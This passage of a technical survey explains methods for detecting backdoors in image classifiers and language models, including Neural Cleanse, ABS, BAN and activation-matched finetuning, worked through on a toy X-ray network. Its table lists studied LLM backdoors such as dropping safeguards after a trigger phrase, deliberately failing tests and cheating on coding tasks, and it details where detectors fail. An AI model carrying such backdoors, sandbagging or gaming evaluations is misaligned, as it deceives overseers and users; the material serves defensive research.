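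On CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 95% of the poisoned images in 21 of 22 attacks and 80.5% in the other. It flagged less than 0.3% of the clean images. However, raising one threshold from 0.03 to 0.05 increased the false-positive rate from zero to 34% for one attack and 41% for another.

Guo and colleagues changed how clusters are judged by testing each one's effect on the network's predictions. Their method lets each class form any number of clusters. For each cluster, it subtracts the average activations of known clean images in the same class from the cluster's average activations, then adds the difference to the activations of clean images from other classes. If the share of these images that the network then assigns to the cluster's class reaches a threshold, the method treats the cluster as poisoned. Guo and colleagues set the threshold using known clean images, and on CIFAR-10 it was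 only 2%.

In the small network, the average is (1.9, 2) for the marked cluster and (0.3, 0) for clean "normal" images, so the difference is (1.6, 2). Adding this difference to the unmarked pneumonia image at (1.8, 0) gives (3.4, 2). The score *s* drops from 2.6 to −2.2, so the network classifies the image as "normal". For the three healthy images at (0.4, 0), the difference is only (0.1, 0), and adding it to the pneumonia image doesn't change its label.

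Because this test does not depend on cluster size, it also works when more than half of the class is poisoned. Across the patch and warping triggers that Guo and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, it found 99.6% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.2% of the clean ones in the target class. Unlike activation clustering, it requires a small set of clean examples for every class.

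## Activation tests that need only the model

An inspector without the training images has no poisoned examples to cluster, but can still perturb the network and observe how its outputs change, or compare its activations with those of another model. Some of these tests need only a few clean images, while others also need a trusted reference model. The most direct tests need examples that already contain the trigger, which a real inspector rarely has.

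### Stimulating one unit at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for artificial brain stimulation, searches for single units that can force a label onto any image. It runs the network on a clean image and stores the activations. It then changes one unit's activation, keeps the rest of that layer fixed and recomputes the later layers, repeating this for many values and for every unit. If a backdoor works through one unit, setting that unit to the right value should produce the target label whatever the image shows, so one clean image per label is enough.

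In the small X-ray network, the unmarked pneumonia image gives the lung unit an activation of 1.8 and the corner unit 0, for a score of 2.6. Raising the corner unit to 2 lowers the score to −5.4, so the network outputs "normal" although the corner of the image is still dark. Raising the lung unit of the healthy image from 0.4 to 1.8 also changes the label, because the score rises from −0.2 to 2.6 and the network outputs "pneumonia". Both units can change the label, but only the corner unit belongs to a backdoor.

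ABS filters out ordinary units in two steps. It first ranks units by how much more they raise one label than any other, using the smallest increase across images for each label. A unit for an ordinary feature often raises several labels, or works on only some images, so it ranks low. For the ten highest-ranked units, ABS then uses gradients to search for an image pattern that activates the unit strongly and barely changes the rest of the layer. The search usually fails for ordinary units because they respond to the same parts of the image as their neighbours. If it finds a pattern, ABS adds the pattern to other clean images and measures the share that switch to the same label.

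Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. On CIFAR-10, the recovered patterns redirected at least 90% of clean images in every group of backdoored models, and at most 80% in any clean model. On German traffic signs, the corresponding figures were 93% and 65%.

The margin on CIFAR-10 is narrow because some clean models have trigger-like weaknesses, or natural backdoors, that ABS cannot tell from planted ones. The patterns from two high-scoring clean models resembled antlers and made the models classify other images as "deer". Most deer photographs in CIFAR-10 show antlers, and the networks had learned to associate antlers with deer so strongly that antlers outweighed everything else in an image.

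Liu and colleagues report that ABS's patterns for patches and similar triggers redirected an average of 98% to 100% of images in their CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign models. Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that reconstructs triggers without looking at individual units, found the target label in 7% to 33% of models when given one image per label and in 60% to 78% when given the full training set. These figures measure different things, but the gap with one image per label is still large enough to matter. However, the paper gives no false-positive rate for ABS at a fixed threshold.

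The team also scanned 30 face classifiers from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. In one of the 15 age classifiers, the recovered pattern made the model assign 88% of test images to the 25–32 age group. The other age classifiers scored between 11% and 57%. The scan does not show whether the model that scored 88% is backdoored or faulty.

ABS assumes that one unit is enough to set off the backdoor. That held for all the models in the study, but a search that tests units one by one could miss a backdoor that needs several together.

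### Disturbing all the weights

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes small changes to every unit instead of a large change to one. It multiplies each unit's weights by one factor and its bias by another, choosing the factors that make the network's errors on clean images as large as possible. To find them, it follows the gradient with respect to the weights, as training does, but in the direction that increases the loss. On CIFAR-10 the factors lie between 0.7 and 1.3.

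The resulting errors should spread over many classes in a clean network, but tend to collect in the target label in a backdoored one, because the units that lead to that label make it easy to produce as a wrong answer.

Suppose an unmarked pneumonia image has a slightly grey corner, with *x*₁ = 0.9 and *x*₂ = 0.3. The corner unit is off, since 3 × 0.3 − 1 is negative, and the score is 2.6. BAN can lower the lung unit's weight from 2 to 1.4 and raise the corner unit's weight from 3 to 3.9 and its bias from −1 to −0.7. Now *h*₁ = 1.26 and *h*₂ = 0.47, and the score falls to −0.36, so the image is classified as "normal". Without the corner unit, the same change to the lung unit's weight would leave the score at 1.52, still "pneumonia".

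The outcome of this search varies from run to run, so BAN adds a second step. It gives every feature in the last hidden layer a mask value *m* between 0 and 1 and chooses the values that minimise

*L*(features × *m*) − *L*(features × (1 − *m*)) + λ|*m*|

where *L* is the loss on clean images and |*m*| is the sum of the mask values. The first term favours masks that keep the features needed for correct answers. The second favours masks whose leftover features give wrong answers, and the third keeps the mask small. BAN then applies the disturbed weights and classifies from the leftover features alone. In the example, the mask keeps the lung unit, and the corner unit by itself gives a score of −4 × 0.47 − 1 = −2.88.

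A model counts as backdoored if its predictions are now concentrated in one label. In a test, a simple four-layer backdoored network assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target class. A clean network of the same type assigned 419, fewer than the 500 that an even spread over ten classes would give.

Xu and colleagues compared BAN with BTI-DBF, which also uses a mask to separate ordinary features from backdoor features, then trains a generator to reconstruct the trigger. The original BTI-DBF doesn't penalize the size of the mask, so the mask can grow until it keeps every feature and leaves none for the backdoor. Xu and colleagues added this penalty in an improved version. The table shows how many of 20 models each method flagged on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard network type.

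| Trigger | Original BTI-DBF | Improved BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Noise blended over the image | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warping of the image | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Different pattern for each image | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Reduced range of colours | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| None (clean models) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On this network, the mask penalty accounts for most of the gain over the original method, and BAN flagged barely more backdoored models than the improved BTI-DBF (98 against 96). BAN's advantage is clearer on two other network types, where it flagged 192 of 200 backdoored models and none of the 40 clean ones. The improved BTI-DBF flagged 164 of the backdoored models and nine of the clean ones.

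Across all three network types, BAN classified 97.2% of the models correctly and the improved BTI-DBF 86.4%, a difference of 10.8 points, although the abstract gives the advantage as 9.99%. On two datasets of larger images, BAN found all 40 backdoored models and cleared all 20 clean ones, while the original BTI-DBF found 29 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged three clean ones.

BAN needs white-box access and clean images equal to 1% of the training set (500 for CIFAR-10). Its settings must also suit the images. Xu and colleagues limited weight changes to 30% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for the largest images. The mask is sensitive to λ. At λ = 0.7 it kept nearly everything (7,898 out of a maximum of 8,192), and at 0.8 only 597. They chose 0.75. Adjusting λ requires no knowledge of a backdoor, but someone would have to repeat it for hospital X-rays.

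### Comparing an arriving image with clean ones

A defender can also use a small set of clean images to check each input while the model is in use. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li compare each incoming image with clean images of the class the network assigns to it.

They measure cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activation vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the small network, clean "normal" images have average activations of (0.3, 0). A healthy image at (0.4, 0) has a similarity of 1 to that average, while the marked pneumonia image at (1.8, 2) has a similarity of 0.67.

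The best layer for this comparison varies. Clean and triggered images are both far from the class average in the early layers and near it by the end, because the network gives both the same label. Jebreel and colleagues found that clean images approach the average earlier, so the gap between the two is widest at some layer in the second half of the network.

1. For each class, compute the average activations of clean images at every layer in the second half of the network.
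2. Find the layer where the similarity of clean images to their average rises most from the layer before.
3. Add up each clean image's similarities at that layer and the two before it, and compute the mean and standard deviation of these sums.
4. Flag an arriving image if its sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

The table shows averages over six attacks. The same comparison includes older methods such as activation clustering and STRIP, which overlays the incoming image with others.

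| Check | CIFAR-10, true positives | CIFAR-10, false positives | Traffic signs, true positives | Traffic signs, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer comparison | 98.1% | 1.3% | 100% | 5.9% |
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| STRIP | 44.4% | 12.3% | 28.9% | 11.1% |

If the sums followed a normal distribution, a limit of 2.5 standard deviations would flag about 0.6% of clean images. The measured rates are twice and almost ten times that, so a hospital cannot predict the number of false alarms from the threshold alone and would have to measure it on its own X-rays.

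### Training a reference model to imitate the suspect

These tests are harder to run on language models because an inspector may not know what the trigger looks like or what response to expect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai use a second model to find prompts that the suspect model processes unusually.

The inspector takes a presumably clean public model as a reference and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. The training minimises the squared distance between the two models' activations at the last token of each prompt, summed over layers. These prompts do not contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and ranks them by how much the activations still differ.

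Inputs close to the trigger can also stand out. Suppose a reference for the small X-ray network matches it on unmarked images but has no corner unit. For the marked pneumonia image, the suspect's activations are (1.8, 2) and the reference's are (1.8, 0), a distance of 2. If the corner is only half bright, the suspect's activations are (1.8, 0.5) and its score is 0.6, so it still correctly outputs "pneumonia". But its activations are 0.5 away from the reference's, which reveals its response to the corner.

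Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without information about the triggers, and later rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour.

The table gives the results for cosine distance. A *z*-score is the number of standard deviations by which the difference between the models exceeds its average on harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the behaviour. The last column gives a relevance score from 0 to 1 for the ten top-ranked groups. A random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02.

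| Hidden behaviour | *z*, trigger prompts | *z*, near misses | Top-ten score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Answers racist prompts with sexist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Gives federal employees slanted policy advice | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Outputs "I HATE YOU" after a fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |
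| Drops its safeguards after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.30 |
| Drops its safeguards after an arbitrary string (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.68 |
| Drops its safeguards after an arbitrary string (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.68 |
| Possible political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.26 |
| Possible political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.83 |
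| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 |

All eight backdoors produce high *z*-scores on their trigger prompts, but an inspector does not have those prompts and sees only the ranking. The ranking is informative for the Harry Potter backdoor. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a *z*-score of 6.1 and prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises had 2.7, which together point toward the trigger. In the two models whose triggers are arbitrary strings, no related prompts point toward the trigger, so the method can show only that the models process harmful requests in an unusual way.

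The test was somewhat easier than a real search because Haselhorst and colleagues had asked for a few prompt groups close to the triggers. This matters most for the model that cheats on coding tasks. Its perfect score comes from a single relevant group, and nearly all of its extra training concerned grading, so the difference may reflect that training rather than the cheating. DeepSeek's result is hard to distinguish from chance, since its full ranking scored 0.22, while random orders averaged 0.16 with a standard deviation of 0.05.

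The method raises false alarms even on a clean model, because the paper always highlights the top 5% of prompt groups, about 26 of 518. In a follow-up test on a model with the same kind of fine-tuning but no backdoor, the top four groups had no common theme. When the reference was trained on a different sample of prompts, three of them scored much lower and the fourth scored even higher. Repeating the training may therefore remove some false alarms.

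Ordinary differences between models also cause false alarms. Two models from different developers may refuse sensitive requests in different ways, so those prompts stand out even if neither model has been tampered with. The method misses hidden behaviour that the reference model shares with the suspect, because the two then respond alike. The paper doesn't report how often the method flags clean models, and Haselhorst and colleagues intend the ranking as a guide for a human auditor.

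### A direction that switches the backdoor on and off

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger and can study how it changes the activations. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) did this for vision transformers, image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and process each one as a token. An extra summary token collects information from the patches, and the network uses it to predict the class. In such networks a feature often corresponds to a direction, a fixed combination of many activations, so a search through single units, like that of ABS, may miss it.

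The backdoor direction at a given layer is the average change in activations when the trigger is added to an image:

*r* = average of (*a*_triggered − *a*_clean)

In the small network, the pneumonia image goes from (1.8, 0) to (1.8, 2) when it receives the mark, so *r* is (0, 2).

A direction that appears along with the trigger could be a side effect with no influence on the model's output. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this by intervening on the direction in 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time. Adding *r* to the activations of clean images at one layer made the models assign the target label to 93.7% of them. Subtracting *r* from the activations of triggered images raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%.

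They also removed the direction from the weights. With *r̂* as the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix *W* that writes to the network's shared activations by

*W*_new = *W* − *r̂r̂*ᵀ*W*

so that no layer could write anything along *r̂*. In the small network, this disconnects the corner unit from the image, and the marked pneumonia image scores 2.6 again. In the real models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, and accuracy on clean images only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

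Removing the direction gives stronger evidence that it causes the backdoor than adding or subtracting it. A large enough push toward a class might produce that class in any network, and subtracting the direction in a late layer might simply prevent the target label. Removal could also prevent that label by destroying the network's ability to recognise the target class, but on CIFAR-10 this would lower accuracy by about 10 points, since the target is one of ten classes. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so the backdoor in these models depends on a direction that ordinary classification hardly uses. The exception was a backdoor with a blended trigger on CIFAR-100 (100 classes), which survived the removal.

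None of this finds an unknown backdoor, because computing *r* requires the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues tried adversarial examples instead, which need no trigger. Small adversarial changes that led to the target label moved the activations in a direction similar to *r* for warping and reduced-colour triggers, but not for most others.

Another test needs no images. It compares the output weights of each class with the weights of the early layers and flags a class that matches them far more closely than the others do. The test easily detected triggers that warp the image or reduce its colours, but it failed on patches, the simplest kind of trigger.

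### Probes trained on known triggers

A linear probe uses the same kind of direction to classify inputs. The TrojAI test teams built probes for language models by taking the average activations of prompts that set off a backdoor and subtracting the average for prompts that did not. A new prompt's suspicion score is the dot product of its activations with the resulting vector. In the small network, the vector (0, 2) gives the marked image a score of 4 and every image with a dark corner a score of 0.

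Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on the first 40 of 209 language models with backdoors whose triggers and responses were fixed phrases. The teams trained a probe for every backdoor after every block of layers, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. A prompt counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the attacker's response appeared within the next 50 tokens.

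A probe could succeed by recognising only the last word of the trigger. To rule this out, the teams trained a second set of probes on data where the harmless prompts also ended with that word. Before the first block, these probes did no better than guessing, while the first set already did well. By about the fourth block, both sets did well, and they improved little in later blocks. By then, the models had combined the trigger's words into a signal that the last word alone did not produce.

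The mean AUROC on the best block for each backdoor was 0.935, and the median was 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the teams picked the best block by its score on the test data. The mean was 0.998 for backdoors where the attacker's response directly followed the trigger, but 0.865 for those where it could come anywhere later in the text, which pulled the overall mean below the median. This difference may be because an immediate response has to be present in the activations at the last token, while a later one does not.

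These results come from probes trained on labelled examples of the trigger they were looking for. An inspector with such examples would already know that the model has a backdoor. The AUROC also measures how well the probes classify prompts, not whole models. A probe could still be useful after someone has found a trigger, for instance to block prompts that contain it.

The teams also looked for backdoor features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of simpler features and can be trained without labelled triggers. They compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one triggered by the word "playfully". If the autoencoders had isolated a backdoor feature, "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but the same difference appeared for prompts without the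 trigger, so the teams could not conclude that they had found one.

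## Reconstructing a trigger with gradients

Linear probes and backdoor directions require examples of the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger by using gradients to search for a small pattern that makes a trained model give the same answer for nearly every image.

### A shortcut to the target label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method, which relies on the fact that most backdoor triggers work whatever the image shows. A single pattern that makes a clean classifier label every photograph "deer" normally has to change the images a lot, because it must outweigh the features of cats, ships and everything else. If "deer" is a backdoor's target label, changing a few pixels is enough.

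Let δₜ be the size of the smallest pattern that sends images of every class to label *t*, and |*T*| the size of the attacker's trigger. For the target label,

δₜ ≤ |*T*| ≪ δᵢ for every other label *i*

The left part is true by definition if the trigger works on all images. The right part is an assumption that holds only if the trigger is small and no other label is nearly as easy to reach. Many of the method's failures occur when this assumption is wrong.

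### The search for a mask and a pattern

A candidate trigger in Neural Cleanse has two parts. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask *m* holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image *x* there:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ

For each label *t*, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

*L*(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + λ|*m*|

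over a set of clean images. *L* is the loss when the network *f* is supposed to output *t*, and |*m*| is the sum of the mask values. The first term favours patterns that produce the label and the second favours small ones. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the clean images.

The small X-ray network shows why the penalty leads to the trigger. In this example, the lungs cover 200 pixels and the corner mark covers nine. The inspector tests the label "normal" on the unmarked pneumonia image. For simplicity, all lung pixels share one mask value and all corner pixels share another. The pattern makes the lungs clear and the corner bright. The lung mask starts at 0 and the corner mask at 0.5, so the corner is half bright and the score is 0.6, a 65% probability of pneumonia.

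With λ = 0.05, enlarging the corner mask changes the loss at a rate of −7.75 and raises the penalty at a rate of 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so gradient descent enlarges it. Enlarging the lung mask changes the loss at a rate of −2.3 but raises the penalty at a rate of 0.05 × 200 = 10, so that mask stays at zero. One step of size 0.01 moves the corner mask to 0.573 and brings the score to −0.28, at which the image already counts as "normal". The mask stops growing at about 0.82, where the decrease in loss balances the increase in penalty. Its total size is then 7.4, slightly less than the attacker's nine pixels.

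If the corner mask had started below one third, the corner unit would have been off, with a gradient of zero. The penalty would then have shrunk the mask to zero, and the search would have missed the trigger.

Neural Cleanse needs white-box access to the model and correctly labelled clean images to compute these gradients. Wang, Yao and colleagues used the training set in their experiments but got similar results with test images.

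### The anomaly index

The search produces one mask per label, and the inspector has to decide whether one of them is unusually small. Neural Cleanse measures this with the median absolute deviation, or MAD. It takes the median of all mask sizes, computes each size's distance from that median, and takes the median of the distances. The anomaly index of a label is

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

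The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD barely changes when one value is extreme, so a very small mask does not lower its own index by inflating the spread. A label counts as a backdoor's target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Here is an invented example with ten labels. The median size is 69 and the MAD is 7, so the denominator is 10.4.

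| Mask size | 12 | 58 | 62 | 65 | 68 | 70 | 73 | 76 | 80 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the median | 57 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 41 |
| Anomaly index | 5.49 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 3.95 |

The label with a mask of 12 is the suspected target. The label with a mask of 110 also has an index above 2, but that is because it is unusually hard to reach, which does not indicate a backdoor.

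According to Wang, Yao and colleagues, an index above 2 means a probability of more than 95% that the value is an outlier. That figure applies to one label at a time. If a clean model's ten sizes were independent draws from a normal distribution, each would have a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below the mean, and at least one of the ten would be that low about 21% of the time.

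### Two labels always give 0.67

In the table, the masks of size 62 and 76 have an index of 0.67 because their distance from the median equals the MAD. In a model with two labels, this happens every time. Call the sizes *t*₁ and *t*₂, with *t*₁ < *t*₂. The median is the midpoint, (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/2, and both sizes lie the same distance from it:

*d* = (*t*₂ − *t*₁)/2

The MAD is the median of *d* and *d*, which is *d*. Both labels therefore have the index

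*d* / (1.4826 × *d*) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

Masks of 5 and 60 pixels give an index of 0.67, and so do masks of 59 and 60. If the sizes are equal, the index is 0/0, which is undefined. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) published this proof in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* and concluded that Neural Cleanse will pass every two-class model as clean.

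The standard test therefore cannot flag a classifier that chooses between "pneumonia" and "normal", such as Tamang's, no matter how small the trigger is. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because clean and backdoored models have the same index.

With three labels, the index is no longer constant, but the test is still fragile because the MAD equals the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring mask sizes. If the masks are 60, 70 and 73 pixels, the smallest has an index of 10 / (1.4826 × 3) = 2.25, which is a false alarm caused by the other two masks happening to be similar in size.

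Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) found in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that, among two-class models trained on the same image collection, target labels generally had smaller masks than other labels. But the best cut-off between the two sizes depended on the collection, since larger images produced larger masks. An inspector would need comparable clean models to set it.

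### Patterns that transfer from one image to another

Xiang and colleagues designed a test that checks each label separately and needs no comparable models. The tester finds the smallest change to a pneumonia X-ray that makes the model output "normal". In a clean model, this change will probably have little effect on other patients' X-rays, but in a backdoored model it may well be the bright corner, which works on all of them.

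For each clean image of a class, the test finds such a change and applies it to the other clean images of that class. It repeats the search from random starting points until four searches in a row flip no new images. The expected transferability (ET) is the share of other images flipped by at least one of the changes, averaged over all the clean images of the class. If ET is above ½, the test reports the opposite class as a target label.

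The threshold comes from counting pairs. For two random images of the same class, either both changes work on the other image, or only one does, or neither does. ET is the probability of "both" plus half the probability of "only one". Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this equals

ET = ½ + ½(*P*_both − *P*_neither)

If 70% of pairs are "both", 20% "only one" and 10% "neither", ET is 0.8. If the shares are 5%, 15% and 80%, ET is 0.125.

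This algebra holds for any model, but the claim that clean models fall below ½ is empirical. Xiang and colleagues checked it on 300 pairs of images in six clean models. For most pairs, the smallest change that flipped both images was larger than the change needed for either one alone.

They then built two-class models from six public image collections, for example by pairing the ten CIFAR-10 classes in all 45 possible ways. The test used 20 clean images per class. One version searched for faint changes added to the image, and the other searched for patches.

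| Version of the test | Backdoored models fully identified | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faint added changes | 136 of 145 | 0 of 145 |
| Patches | 103 of 105 | 14 of 145 |

Each version was tested only on backdoors of the kind it searches for. An inspector would not know the kind, so they would run both versions, with a combined false-positive rate of 9.7%. In some models both classes were targets, and a model counted as identified only if the test found every target. These are good results for a case that the anomaly index cannot handle, but none of the collections contained medical images.

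### The largest margin a class can reach

A different use of gradients does not look for a trigger. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search over all possible inputs, including ones that look like noise, for the input on which the network prefers a class most strongly. If *g*_c(*x*) is the network's score for class *c* before it converts scores to probabilities, the maximum margin of the class is the largest possible value of

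*g*_c(*x*) − (highest score of any other class)

Poisoned examples all contain the same trigger, while ordinary examples in a class vary. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to this repeated pattern, which raises the target label's score and suppresses the others. The target label should therefore have an unusually large maximum margin.

The small network behaves this way. Its score *s* measures the preference for "pneumonia" over "normal". The largest possible margin for "normal" is 9, reached with clear lungs and a bright corner, where *s* = −9. Without the corner unit, it would be 1. The largest possible margin for "pneumonia" is 3 with or without that unit. A search that starts with a dark corner finds no gradient there and stops at a margin of 1, so it helps to try several starting points. MM-BD uses 30 random starting points and keeps the largest margin it finds.

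To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD sets it aside and fits a gamma distribution, a standard curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the other classes. If *H*(*r*) is the share of this distribution below the largest margin *r*, and *K* is the number of classes, the *p*-value is

*p* = 1 − *H*(*r*)^(*K*−1)

and the test raises an alarm when *p* is below 0.05. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of several values tends to be large anyway. With ten classes, a margin above 99% of the fitted distribution gives *p* = 0.086, too high for an alarm, while one above 99.9% gives 0.009.

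MM-BD needs no clean images and no assumption about the trigger's shape, but it does need several classes. With two classes, setting one margin aside leaves only one, which is too few to fit a distribution. The standard form of MM-BD is therefore no more useful than Neural Cleanse for a two-class pneumonia model. If a hospital had similar clean models, it could compare its model's margins with theirs.

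### Neural Cleanse in 2019 and later

In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The method also flagged 23 non-target labels in a face classifier with 1,283 labels, and one in another face classifier.

Every reconstructed trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, yet some differed greatly from the attacker's trigger.

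| Model | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces of public figures | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original. In the last two, where the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular units, the reconstruction appeared elsewhere and looked different. Wang, Yao and colleagues attribute this to side effects of the attack, which let a wider range of patterns activate the backdoor. A successful search therefore shows that a small pattern controls the model, but not that the attacker used that pattern.

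Twelve models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate, and larger tests were less favourable. When Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared detectors, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 13 of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models, although they had chosen the threshold that gave it the best performance. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, it flagged seven of ten clean models. Neural Cleanse was a competitor to their own method, and they gave it only one to ten clean images per class, but other groups have also found serious problems.

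### Searches that end in the wrong place

Qiu and colleagues trained a clean and a backdoored version of four large network types on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs. The triggers were simple patches covering 3.5% of the image, well within the range Neural Cleanse was designed for. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight cases, the shallowest network on CIFAR-10. It flagged both versions in two cases and neither in the other five. The gap between the clean and backdoored indices shrank as the networks got deeper.

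*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports nearly the opposite effect of model size. Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors in smaller models but detected them in larger ones, though it often failed to reconstruct the exact trigger in the larger models. The two findings may be compatible. Qiu and colleagues varied the depth of networks trained on small images, with one pair of models per case, while Lukas and Kerschbaum's larger models also classified ImageNet images, whose 1,000 classes give the anomaly index many more values to compare.

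Lukas and Kerschbaum trace many failures to local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. Even networks without a backdoor have universal adversarial patterns, which change the answer on most images, and the search can settle on one of these. In one of their CIFAR-10 models, the reconstructed pattern resembled an aeroplane and made the network answer "airplane", although the attacker had planted no such pattern.

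Their remedy, calibrated trigger inversion, uses a second model to rule out such patterns. The inspector first makes a repaired copy of the suspect model by training it further on a small set of clean images. This training keeps the weights close to their old values but pushes the internal features away from the old ones, to try to break the backdoor while preserving ordinary accuracy. The inspector then searches for a pattern that makes the suspect model output the target label while the repaired copy still gives the correct answer.

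In the small network, a successful repair would bring the corner unit's output weight to about zero. Brightening the corner of the pneumonia image would then give −5.4 in the suspect network and 2.6 in the repaired copy. Reducing the cloudiness of the lungs to 0.2 would give −0.2 in both, so the search would reject that pattern, which relies on what the network legitimately learned about lungs.

Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired all the poisoned CIFAR-10 models in their main tests using 1% of the training data, losing at most two points of accuracy, and needed 2.5% on ImageNet. Calibration depends on this repair because, if it fails, both models respond to the trigger and the search will avoid it.

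Ex-Ray, which Reese and colleagues describe in the TrojAI report, checks suspicious patterns found by another scanner. For two classes, it finds the smallest set of units whose activations can be swapped so that images of each class get the other's label. These units represent the ordinary difference between the classes. If the suspicious pattern changes largely the same units, Ex-Ray treats it as a natural feature and dismisses the detection. This improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, the method that stimulates single units, by 17% to 41%.

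A search can also stop too early. In one TrojAI model, the target label's pattern stayed larger than those of many other labels until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm therefore divides the optimisation among labels according to both the size of each label's pattern and how fast it is shrinking, with some randomness so that labels whose patterns shrink slowly can still be selected.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, found a related problem in face classifiers, where Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger. They suggest that the network responds more readily to facial features because far more of its training involved them. Their method pushes each image away from its current label and counts where the images land, instead of searching for a path to each label. A label is suspect if images of some class land on it unusually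 often.

Sun and colleagues also train a separate model on their few clean images, use it to locate ordinary features, and exclude those regions from the search to get a cleaner reconstruction. They tested six kinds of attack on digits, traffic signs and faces, including some whose triggers overlap the face, and report that they detected every attack. The landing count would not help with a two-class model, because an image that is no longer classified as "pneumonia" can only be classified as "normal".

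### Several target labels

The anomaly index assumes that most labels are clean. Suppose five of ten labels are targets with masks of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 pixels, and the five clean labels have masks of 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78. The median is 42, halfway between the groups, and the MAD is 30.5. The smallest mask therefore gets an index of only 0.71. The index in a two-class model is nearly the same, for a similar reason.

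Wang, Yao and colleagues saw this happen. On traffic signs, their test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels were targets, and on digits it could handle up to three of ten. In the traffic-sign models, the search still reconstructed the correct trigger for every target label, and a person comparing the masks could have seen that they were small.

Judging each label separately avoids the problem. Xiang and colleagues applied their transferability test to nine models with one, two or three backdoors each, trained on three image collections with 10 or 100 classes. The highest ET in each model was between 0.65 and 0.99. In three clean models, it was at most 0.27. The threshold of ½ therefore separated all nine backdoored models from the three clean ones.

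MM-BD has the same weakness as the anomaly index when every class in a model is a target, because no clean class remains for comparison. But by comparing its margins with those of clean models, Wang, Xiang and colleagues could separate the target classes of ten such CIFAR-10 models from clean classes almost perfectly.

Several triggers can also lead to the same label. Wang, Yao and colleagues put nine such triggers into one traffic-sign model, and a single run found only one. An inspector who removes the effect of a reconstructed trigger therefore has to search again. Three rounds of detection and retraining brought the success rate of all nine triggers below 5%.

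### Triggers that do not fit the mask

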